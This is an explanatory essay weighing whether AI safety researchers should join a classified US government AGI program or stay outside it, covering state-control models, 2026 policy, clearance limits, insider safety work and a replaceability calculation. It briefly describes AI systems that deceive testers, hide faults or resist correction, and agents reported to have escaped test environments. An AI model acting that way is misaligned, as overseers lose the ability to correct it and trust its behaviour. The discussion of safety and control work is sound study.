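# Whether AI safety researchers should join a government AGI program or stay outside it

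## What a government AGI program would be and what researchers would choose between

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Private companies, most of them American, lead the effort to build it. In a government AGI program, a state would own, direct or closely control a project to build AGI, and the core work would be classified. Since 2024, several writers have predicted or urged such a program in the United States. It would need people who understand how advanced AI can go wrong, but many of them have doubts about building AGI at all, let alone in secret.

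Safety researchers work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of advanced AI, above all loss of control (a system acting against the people who run it, in ways they cannot undo) and misuse (someone using a system to design a biological weapon, for example). Much of this work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and keep the limits its designers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems more capable than people, and learning how may take longer than building AGI. A safety researcher could take a job in the program, advise it under a security clearance while keeping a post elsewhere, or stay out and criticise it. What each option would involve depends a good deal on the form of state control.

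### Forms of state control

The most discussed form of government AGI program is a single central project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described one in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. The government would not have to own the labs. Aschenbrenner thought a joint venture was more likely, in which the labs and cloud companies would work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do now.

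His main argument is security. He doubts that any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a finished model, and he thinks this alone is nearly enough to require a government project. He also objects to leaving a decisive weapon under a chief executive's command, and he expects competing startups to race through the dangerous period because none can risk slowing down alone. He is less sure about safety than his tone suggests. He admits he is not confident that a government project would handle it competently, but the private alternative looks worse to him.

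In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same security argument as Aschenbrenner but acknowledges that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers a US national project likely, but opposes it on the grounds that it would alarm other nations and probably fail at its own goals.

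Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what would make a centralized project less dangerous, without taking a side on whether one is likely or wise. She also points out that the US government might centralize AGI development without taking over any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services and compel firms to accept defence contracts. The government might use those powers to secure so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a leading model. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

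The government might instead gain power over the labs gradually while leaving them in private hands, which is sometimes called soft nationalisation. This is less dramatic than a takeover and perhaps more probable. It might begin with reporting duties and inspectors, go on to a permanent government liaison in the building or licences for large training runs, and end with seats on the board. Some expect this path mainly because a takeover would be so disruptive. The AI industry is far richer and more entangled with the rest of the economy than nuclear physics was in 1942. Seizing the AI divisions of Google or Meta would bring a long legal fight and might slow the work the state wanted, while contracts and licences could give it most of the control it sought. Aschenbrenner's comparison with defence contractors also points towards this kind of arrangement, so the two predictions are more alike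 than their names imply.

But a central project and gradual government control would feel quite different to researchers. A researcher would choose whether to accept an offer from a central project. Under gradual control, someone who joined a private lab in 2024 could find some years later that half the interesting work requires a clearance, without ever having decided to enter a government program.

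In the loosest arrangement, and the only one that exists, the government runs private companies' models on its classified networks. The companies build and train the models, and the government is a customer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War announced such agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026.

Trump set the wider terms a month later in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. They must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or degrade a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. These are the powers of a demanding customer, but gradual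 government control would also grow from powers like these. Another clause lets agencies develop AI internally where a commercial product does not suit the security needs or the mission, but it does not order anyone to build AGI.

The memorandum also prioritizes research on "steerability" and "controllability". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. A safety researcher who went to work for the US government in late 2026 might find familiar problems under other names, with officials choosing the objectives.

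### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not announced a state-run program to build AGI. Congress was busy with other questions about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a fight over chip exports to China, draft rules on reporting safety incidents, and promises by Democrats, who had just won both houses, to investigate AI companies. Public ownership had advocates, including the columnist Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but it was not government policy.

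The lack of an announcement is only limited evidence that no program exists, because a program could be secret. Trump's June memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and a modest classified effort could run without public notice. A project on Aschenbrenner's scale would be much harder to hide, because it would take hundreds of leading researchers out of private labs and need data centres so large that chip makers and electricity companies would almost certainly notice them.

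There is a public Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, but its name is easy to misunderstand. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI much more capable than any person, but in US official language it now means any AI, because Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to stop writing "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has, for now, the same legal definition as the old one.

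The force has four leaders, whose posts appear in the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026):

- Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence, who heads it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, under secretary of war for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

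Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Super Intelligence Force. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority or budget, and that Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments.

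The Super Intelligence Force's main job is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Scientists as such are not on that list. It also has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which draws on Reuters. That task includes examining how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and what the government could improve under its existing powers. The deadline is the start of February 2027, counting from the announcement.

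So a researcher could not join the force to build AGI or make it safer. *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express, 2026) says it will not work as an AI research laboratory. The force's report could still matter, since a recommendation on the federal role might in principle go as far as a central project. The public hints suggest an emphasis on speed, as Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

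Checks on the leading models currently depend largely on the companies' promises. On 3 December, members of the force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by the end of December each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each is also to have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027.

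### What secrecy means in practice

Classification is a government's decision that releasing certain information would harm national security. US officials mark such information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm they expect. A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may receive information up to one of those levels. It usually follows an investigation of the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and the government can withdraw it. A clearance does not give access to everything at its level, because agencies divide sensitive work into compartments and admit only the cleared people they think need the information. Someone testing whether a model can help make biological weapons might never learn that another team has found that the same model deceives its testers. A clearance also brings legal duties about speaking and publishing,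 some of which last for life.

Aschenbrenner expects the core team of a central project to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He also expects them to work inside a SCIF, a secure facility for handling intelligence secrets.

### The roles open to a researcher

Researchers would choose among five positions, which "inside" and "outside" describe only roughly. A staff member works in the program. A cleared adviser has access to secrets but keeps an outside job. A government evaluator tests models for a public agency but does not build them. An outside researcher does technical safety work at a university, a non-profit or a company. A public critic judges the program from open information. One person can hold more than one position, and outside researchers are often public critics too. The table shows what each position would probably allow in the United States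 under the rules of late 2026 and the usual practice in classified work.

| Role | What they can see | Whom they can tell | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Models, test results and plans in their own compartment | Managers, cleared colleagues who need to know, official complaint channels | Their own work, and nothing more unless the program gives staff a right to call a pause |
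| Cleared adviser | What officials decide to show them | The officials who asked, and other cleared people with a need to know | Nothing; they can advise against a step |
| Government evaluator | Models that companies submit before release, and the agency's own tests | Their agency, and the developer as far as the agency allows | Nothing under the 2026 scheme; the company decides on release |
| Outside researcher | Published work, released models, anything a company opens to them by agreement | Anyone, within the terms of such agreements | Nothing in the program; others may act on their findings |
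| Public critic | Open information | Press, public, Congress | Nothing directly; they may persuade Congress to refuse money |

The evaluator's row is based on an order that Trump signed in June 2026. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The scheme is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. The test for what counts as a frontier model is secret. The National Security Agency applies it and tells developers and researchers the outcome "as appropriate", according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. An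 evaluator who sees a dangerous model weeks before its release may therefore have no one in government to tell who can block it.

The distinction between staff and advisers may also become less clear. In his June memorandum, Trump told the Office of Personnel Management to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who would help with national security problems as needed. Kupor, who runs that office, is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. The reserve could become the usual way for researchers to advise without joining, though its value would depend on what its members were allowed to see.

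The table's last column lists almost no power to stop the program. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would change that. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a dissent channel would have to resolve complaints rather than just record them, with a surrogate speaking for the dissenter to keep them anonymous. Congress would give a board of technical experts above them binding authority over decisions such as training a new model or widening a system's permissions. A seat on that board would be a sixth role, with far more power than the other five.

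She also wants a fast route for warnings to the top, and cites CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence messages, as a precedent. In its first year, 1959, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. According to the most detailed public description, from 1979, any official could write such a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. A similar channel for AI would need a rule about who may hold a warning back, and even a quick warning would not stop a recipient who wanted to continue.

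## The case for joining

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats joining a central project as a duty. The researchers who got the call would find the work stressful, he wrote, but they would be serving the free world and all of humanity. A safety researcher who does not share his enthusiasm, or who thinks nobody should build AGI soon, could still decide to join on more cautious grounds:

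1. The most dangerous systems would exist only inside the program, so only people inside could examine them or make them safer.
2. A small group would make the important decisions, quickly and in private.
3. That group would listen to colleagues whose technical judgment it respected, and much less to anyone outside.
4. The program would go ahead whether or not safety researchers took part.
5. So a safety researcher would probably reduce the danger more by joining than by staying away.

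Researchers can accept this argument without thinking well of the program. Some people in private labs reason in much the same way. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic even though he believes humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, according to the summary of his July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Joe Carlsmith explains his move to the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he does not base his decision on that. He cares more about whether his own presence would do good. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

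If Carlsmith is correct, a researcher could decide whether to accept an offer from a government program without deciding whether the program should exist. Some would not separate the two questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues that building AGI in secret is itself unsafe, and anyone who agrees with him will see some harm in helping a secret program.

### Access and authority

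Some safety research works well enough on released models, but finding out whether a new system deceives its testers requires access to that system, and probably to its training records. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, points out in *ryan greenblatt's shortform* that labs do not give outsiders all the access that some safety research requires. He suggests giving researchers at outside organisations the same access as employees, which would spare them some conflicts of interest and pressure from the lab.

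Researchers can get access without taking a job, at least where a company is willing to grant it. A classified program could also give outside researchers access, but only if they had clearances, and officials would decide what they saw.

Outsiders have also done valuable work. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Wiblin asked Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which outside research had helped most, and Shah named Redwood's. Shah also said that his team had plenty of ideas and mostly knew what to do, but struggled to get it done. Gemini, Google's main model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as running fast and working in several languages. A change that makes it safer can interfere with other requirements in ways nobody foresaw, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

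An outsider who publishes a good idea cannot spend months fitting it into a system that other people keep changing. Shah calls company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in what actually gets done, technically, to make AI systems safe. He runs one of those teams, so he may overrate them. But he describes the work modestly, and his description gives a better reason to be inside than access alone.

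The claim about fast decisions rests mostly on Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expects a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders make life-or-death choices on ambiguous data. In his example, the results of some alignment tests are unclear, and the next model might go wrong. The project could delay the next training run by three months to find out, but intelligence reports then arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. An outside critic could not influence that decision because they would not know about it.

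Shah thinks AI systems will probably speed up AI research dramatically at some point, but over years rather than months, because the first automated researchers will be expensive and inefficient. Congress, the press and published criticism would then have more time to influence the program, and working inside it would matter less. Much of the disagreement about joining may come from different expectations about whether the speedup will take months or years.

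Even in Aschenbrenner's fast scenario, leaders would not necessarily listen to their safety staff. Shah advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. They care about safety to some extent, but everyone is busy, and a proposal has a better chance if it explains exactly what to do and why it won't cause problems elsewhere. Insiders can write such proposals more easily because they know what problems a change might cause.

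Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes a common model in which developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If that model is right, an insider could help without changing anyone's mind, by finding measures that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. The post also warns that developers do not necessarily choose measures by how much safety they provide relative to the usefulness lost.

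But safety staff who can find measures that barely slow the program may still be unable to stop a training run. A director might trust them completely on whether a test is sound and still overrule them on whether to wait. In Aschenbrenner's example, the safety staff might not have clearance to read the report about China, so they could not judge whether it justified the risk. Officials also overruled some of the scientists inside the bomb programs, despite their standing. The argument for joining is weakest here because it depends on the people in charge accepting advice that would set the program back.

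### "Ten people on the inside"

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asks how much a few people could do if their employer was mostly unsympathetic. He imagines an AI company with ten staff who are concerned about catastrophic misalignment. The company is in a hurry and bad at safety. It occasionally talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously.

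He chose a gloomy case because he thinks people who work on AI safety spend too much time planning for a responsible developer with a comfortable lead, and he finds it "scarily plausible" that reality will look more like the situation his ten people face. He still thinks the ten could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were thoughtful. They could gather concrete evidence of danger to persuade others, install safeguards, and do research towards a model that people could more reasonably trust.

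The ten safety researchers would gain influence by being useful and causing little trouble. Shlegeris assumes that the company, like many startups, lets people work on what they choose. The ten have little political capital, so leaving them alone must be easier for the company than firing them. Their safeguards must use few resources and require very little from anyone else, because the company will undo any that make a colleague's work harder.

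Readers disagreed with Shlegeris about how much computing power the ten would get, which largely determines how many experiments they could run. He sometimes imagines 3% of the company's total. One commenter, probably Greenblatt, said he had persuaded Shlegeris to go up to that figure. The commenter's naive starting point was about 1%, since ten people would be 1% of roughly a thousand researchers, but he thought the ten could get more because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable for other purposes too.

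A commenter whom others call Rohin, almost certainly Rohin Shah, also started from 1% but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for an unusually well-chosen group of ten. He reasoned that safety staff would not need unusual amounts of computing power, and that their work would presumably be less useful to the company than everyone else's, since otherwise others would already be doing it.

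Another commenter thought 3% was an enormous amount, probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20%, but only of the computing power it had secured at the time, as the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, explained in AXRP's podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the old amount is only 2% of the new one. The commenter added that OpenAI went back on the promise.

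All these figures are guesses, and the tenfold gap between the highest and lowest matters less than it seems, since Rohin himself thought the ten could do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that they could do "approximately zero useful things" without affecting everyone else's work. He thought Shlegeris vastly underestimated how complicated large companies' systems are and how many constraints they operate under. He later accepted that one kind of monitoring might survive because it would inconvenience few enough people.

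A second commenter agreed with him, saying that in their experience most things in a company only just work, so anyone who wants to change one should offer something in return for the risk of breaking it. Someone else replied that Rohin Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. That may be true, but Shah's interview ten months later suggests that the problem does not depend on hostile managers. Google DeepMind had a safety team before he arrived, and he believes the company cares about safety. If safety changes are slow there, ten people in a company that did not care would probably struggle more.

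The ten researchers might still be useful despite this objection. Another commenter suggested that a safeguard could be worth its inconvenience if it also improved the product. But the objection does affect who should join. Rohin doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much. One reply to him accepted that at least some would need political skill that is uncommon in the field, so a brilliant researcher who lacks it might do more good elsewhere.

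### When the employer is a state

Shlegeris wrote about companies, and some of what helps his ten people would disappear in a government program. They rely on a startup's tolerance for staff who take on work nobody assigned. In a classified program, someone who looked at another team's model without authorisation could lose their clearance. An employee fired by a company may find similar work at a competitor, but losing a clearance shuts a person out of all the government's classified work on AI.

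One commenter worried that a company might stop information from passing between teams, so that safety staff would have to ask each team to check itself. Another replied that poor communication is normal in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, even if nobody plans it. A state program would have that problem and would also divide information into compartments deliberately. A related worry is that a company's leaders might build their most advanced system in a small secret group, without the knowledge of the ten safety staff still on the payroll. Compartments are designed to allow this kind of secrecy, so a researcher who joined a state program to get access to the dangerous system could be kept away from it.

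Evidence of danger would also reach fewer people. At a company, concerned staff can leave and speak publicly. A commenter counted about six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk while announcing their departures. Staff in a secret program could show alarming results to cleared officials and perhaps some members of Congress, but not to the public. Shlegeris also hopes the many concerned people outside will do research the ten insiders can use. If the program were secret, outsiders could still send in published work, but they would have to guess what the ten needed.

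Shlegeris describes several levels of caution a developer might show. At the most reckless level, which he calls the existential war regime, the developer considers losing to its enemy as bad as losing control to AI. A state is much more likely than a company to end up in this regime, where asking for a three-month delay would be close to hopeless.

Yet even reckless generals want weapons they can control, so safety staff who worked on loss of control would be doing work the military needs. Trump already asked for research on controllability in his June memorandum. Staff who worried about officials misusing an obedient system would have far fewer allies. The authority argument may therefore hold for only some of the dangers.

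Joining a state program could also have advantages over joining a company. Aschenbrenner expects the core team to have a few hundred researchers. In a team of 300, ten safety staff would be more than 3% of the headcount. If computing power were shared by headcount, the rule that gave them 1% in the company, they would get roughly Shlegeris's figure. Officials might divide it differently, but ten people would be harder to overlook than in the company.

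A single project would also need only its own leadership's agreement to delay, whereas competing companies would have to agree among themselves, which Aschenbrenner thinks would be difficult. If one program were far ahead of the others, much of the danger would come from it. Shlegeris notes that when several careless companies are equally advanced, staff at one of them can focus on making it safer and leave other companies to do the research that helps everyone. When one program is far ahead, people who can change its systems become more valuable.

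Leaving a government program would probably be harder than leaving a company, however, which affects whether it makes sense to try joining one. Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly to find out whether he could do more good there. He manages his finances so that he can afford to quit. He also agreed in advance that the company must approve what he writes about his own work there, but that he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he found he could not write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A government employee with a clearance would be less free to try a job in this way, given the limits on leaving that Aschenbrenner expects and the lasting duties of secrecy.

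### Replaceability

Whether a program would go ahead without safety researchers is a separate question from whether it would go ahead without a particular researcher's work, because someone else might take the job. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if that researcher declined. A researcher who counts everything they would achieve in the program as the benefit of joining will overestimate that benefit, perhaps greatly.

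Suppose a government AGI program carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and ten safety staff would cut it to 18%. Each person's equal share of that reduction is 0.2 percentage points. If one researcher declined, a substitute would achieve 70% as much, or 0.14 points, so the researcher's joining reduces the risk by only an extra 0.06 points.

Joining also adds risk, because the researcher gives up outside work that would have reduced the risk a little and may help the program move faster. Suppose these together add 0.05 percentage points of risk. The net gain is then 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand of preventing the catastrophe. If *b* is the researcher's share, *s* is how well the substitute would do compared with the researcher, and *c* is the added risk, the net gain is *b*(1 − *s*) − *c*.

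The table shows what happens when one input changes at a time. All figures except the percentages are in percentage points of risk.

| Invented case | Researcher's share | Substitute does | Gain from joining | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 70% as well | 0.06 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| Better substitute | 0.20 | 80% as well | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Empty seat | 0.20 | nothing | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
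| Team half as effective | 0.10 | 70% as well | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Team twice as effective | 0.40 | 70% as well | 0.12 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| Outside work worth more | 0.20 | 70% as well | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Joining stops being the better choice once the substitute would do 75% as well as the researcher. Nobody could estimate the substitute's performance closely enough to tell 70% from 80%, so in the starting case the calculation cannot settle whether to join. It is much more useful at the extremes. If the seat would otherwise stay empty, the researcher should join unless the downside of joining is four times as large as assumed. If the researcher's outside work is unusually valuable, even a fairly poor substitute may be good enough to justify staying outside.

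The 20% figure does not affect the answer once the team's effect is given in percentage points. A very dangerous program is a stronger reason to join only if safety staff can remove more risk there. In Shlegeris's worst case, they might remove less because nobody would let them change anything.

The equal share is also a simplification. The first safety researcher in a program might catch obvious mistakes that nobody else was looking for, while the tenth might add little. A reply in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, apparently from Shlegeris, follows this logic. He usually advises people against leaving an AI company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place. Carlsmith takes seriously the related worry that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the field's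 talent, but he joined because he thought his work suited the company. Later researchers might also add more than the first, since a lone safety researcher might achieve nothing until there were enough colleagues to form a team.

If the substitute would also speed up the program, only the researcher's extra contribution to its speed should count as a downside of joining. If the researcher's joining frees the substitute to do good work outside, that partly makes up for the outside work lost. Carlsmith lists other downsides that are hard to quantify. Colleagues might gradually change his views, and people might take his presence as an endorsement of the company. The apparent endorsement would matter more for a well-known critic, whose name could reassure Congress about a program it could not inspect.

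Clearance rules would probably make an eligible safety researcher harder to replace in a government program than at a private lab, perhaps much harder. The United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens, and many AI researchers are not citizens. Others would fail an investigation or refuse to submit to one. A private lab can often find a replacement from an international pool, but a government program that needed ten cleared specialists quickly might leave some positions empty or fill them with people from other fields. The size of the difference would depend on how many others had received the same offer, and the program might not be willing to tell the researcher that number.

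## The case for staying outside

Some researchers would refuse to join a government AGI program because they expect joining to do more harm than good. Others think taking part would be wrong even if it did some good. Many people hold both views, but proof that insiders make such a program safer would address only the first objection.

### A few dozen judges

Kokotajlo set out his objection to secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025). He was writing about a company that reaches AGI and secretly tells the White House, but most of his reasoning applies at least as well to a classified government program.

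He guessed that leading companies at the time typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected leaders to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for making the newest systems trustworthy and finding out whether they had succeeded. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

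The people inside an AGI project would face very hard questions. Should the system ever lie for the greater good? Whose side should it take if the company and the government fell out? Should the project spend a lot of time and money retraining the system so that people could follow its reasoning, if that made it less powerful? Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally grave arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

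More experts would help, but he thinks leaders would fear leaks too much to let many into the project. The president could not judge the technical case alone and would hesitate to call in outsiders who could, because any of them might leak. If an employee exposed the project, a president who already knew about it would be inclined to see the employee as a traitor.

The small number matters because of how alignment can fail. People can notice and fix many faults in an AI system, but some faults lead the system to hide them or resist correction. Kokotajlo thinks even one fault of this second kind could be catastrophic once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, and he expects hurried development to produce a few. Rockets still blow up even though engineers can simulate launches using well-understood physics. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting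 what goals a system will learn in training, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterwards. He thinks secrecy will most likely produce a superhuman system that its overseers wrongly believe to be aligned, partly because they would want to believe it.

Kokotajlo would have companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. The companies would also publish a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, and let their own staff criticise it in public without approval. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Ten thousand people are nearly 300 times as many as three dozen, so the headcount fits his range, though outsiders would see less than staff and many would repeat each other's work. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would hear from more people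 first.

He used to think openness would make things worse by intensifying the race to build AGI. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Several readers of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* disagreed in the comments. One argued that American companies probably spy on each other less successfully than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so publishing internal results could greatly speed up competitors by showing them which research was working. Someone replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know already, and that secrecy mainly lets everyone else dismiss the warnings as hype. Some commenters agreed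 that monitoring for misuse could work well if each researcher had a small allowance and people audited about 0.1% of the exchanges.

Another reader doubted that openness would spread power, arguing that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman system has the power and that nobody knows how to combine a whole society's preferences faithfully. This is a serious problem for Kokotajlo's hope of preventing a small group from taking control, but much less of a problem for his claim that more people would find more faults.

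Kokotajlo addressed companies and governments, and he did not advise researchers on whether to join. His argument could support refusing. If a program is unsafe because too few people can check it, one more cleared employee barely helps, and the outside world loses someone who could have spoken freely. But his argument could also support joining. If only thirty people will judge whether the system is safe, replacing one careless judge with a careful one could matter a lot, and a person inside could argue for letting others in. However, a security officer would probably be least willing to hire the people who most wanted to open the program up.

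So his argument is much stronger against starting a secret program than against joining one that already exists. To refuse to join because of the secrecy, a researcher also has to believe that the program would never become more open through the efforts of people inside it, or that their own work would be more valuable outside.

### Lending credibility and speed

Opponents of safety jobs at AI companies argue that a company can point to its safety staff to look responsible, which helps it resist stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers who would otherwise hesitate. They add that safety staff may speed the company up, because leaders might hold back a system they could not control, and making it controllable removes that reason to wait. Both arguments would also apply to a state program.

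Defenders of these jobs usually repeat the replaceability argument that if worried researchers refused, the company would hire less worried ones. They also think the people building the systems would take the dangers more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone worried about them. Safety staff can put their warnings in writing, and if they see something flagrantly reckless, they can expose it, which people outside cannot do. Critics answer that employees rarely expose anything, and that those waiting for the right moment to object tend to keep waiting.

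The defence is somewhat weaker in a classified program, where exposing recklessness could be a crime. The charge about credibility also depends on how secret the program is. A wholly secret program would gain little public trust from hiring a famous critic, because the public would not know who worked there. A program that the government had announced, but whose work was classified, would gain more trust, both in Congress and among hesitant recruits. If the program allowed it, a researcher could limit this effect by stating before joining that they did not endorse the program, as Carlsmith more or less did with Anthropic.

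Whether safety work speeds up the use of dangerous systems depends on what leaders would do without it. If they would use an uncontrollable system anyway, making it more controllable does not make the danger arrive sooner. If they would wait until the system was truly safe, the work lets them use it sooner, but the system is less dangerous by then. The work does harm when it makes a system look controllable enough to use when it is not. Tests that find only the easy faults could have that effect. A researcher who expected to provide mostly this kind of reassurance would have a good reason to stay outside.

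### Fallout and the test ban

The best evidence for working outside comes from the campaign against atmospheric nuclear tests. In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded bombs whose fallout drifted around the world. Scientists with no access to weapons secrets helped make the fallout a political problem.

In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling wrote to thousands of American scientists asking them to support an appeal to stop nuclear weapons tests. More than 2,000 agreed within ten days of his drafting it, according to the National Library of Medicine. Pauling released the appeal on 3 June and sent President Eisenhower a copy. Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "to be out of their own field of competence". On 15 January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations another petition, with 9,235 signatures from around the world.

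A petition could show that many scientists were worried, but researchers in St. Louis found a way to tell parents what was happening to their own children. Strontium 90, a radioactive substance in fallout, collects in bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. In August 1958 the biologist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that countries collect milk teeth and measure it. That December, scientists at Washington University and a citizens' group called the St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information began doing this. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that parents gave 320,000 teeth, with schools, churches, dentists and scout groups helping to collect them. Each child got a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science".

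The scientists ground the teeth to powder and measured the ratio of strontium 90 to calcium. To compare similar teeth, they grouped them by type, place, date of birth and whether the child had been bottle-fed or breast-fed. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published the first results in *Science* in late 1961. Incisors from bottle-fed St. Louis children born in the second half of 1951 held 0.188 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) of strontium 90 per gram of calcium. For children born three years later, the figure was 0.588, about three times as much.

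The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, already knew of the danger. It had secretly collected more than 1,500 human samples, many of them from dead children whose parents had not consented. In November 1954 its director of biology and medicine told an advisory committee that strontium 90 had increased in New York's milk. The tooth survey's main contribution was to publicize a danger that insiders had known about for years. People inside a secret program are least able to provide that publicity.

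The survey's organisers also had help from the government they were criticising. The US Public Health Service paid part of the laboratory costs, and the results reached President Kennedy through his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In August 1963, Eric Reiss, Louise's husband and also a doctor, cited the build-up of fallout in people when he urged the Senate to support a test ban. The Senate approved the treaty soon afterwards by a large majority. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped lead the campaign, thought parents' letters had persuaded senators because the parents could explain exactly why strontium 90 was dangerous.

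#### How much credit the outsiders deserve

Alvarez and Mangano say the survey played a key role in the treaty. They are not neutral, since Mangano runs the research group that now owns the remaining teeth. The Missouri Encyclopedia says only that the survey's announcement of a thirtyfold rise in children's strontium 90 "preceded" the treaty. It also suggests that the survey and local activism probably contributed to Eisenhower's temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests in 1959. Any such effect must have come from the campaign's publicity, because Reiss did not publish the first results until 1961.

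According to the History News Network, Kennedy was already seeking a test ban, but the uproar about children clearly influenced him. When he announced the agreement in July 1963, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". That suggests the campaign had at least given him the best argument for his treaty. The outsiders probably made the treaty easier to ratify and perhaps made Kennedy want it more. None of these accounts shows that the outsiders were necessary for the treaty.

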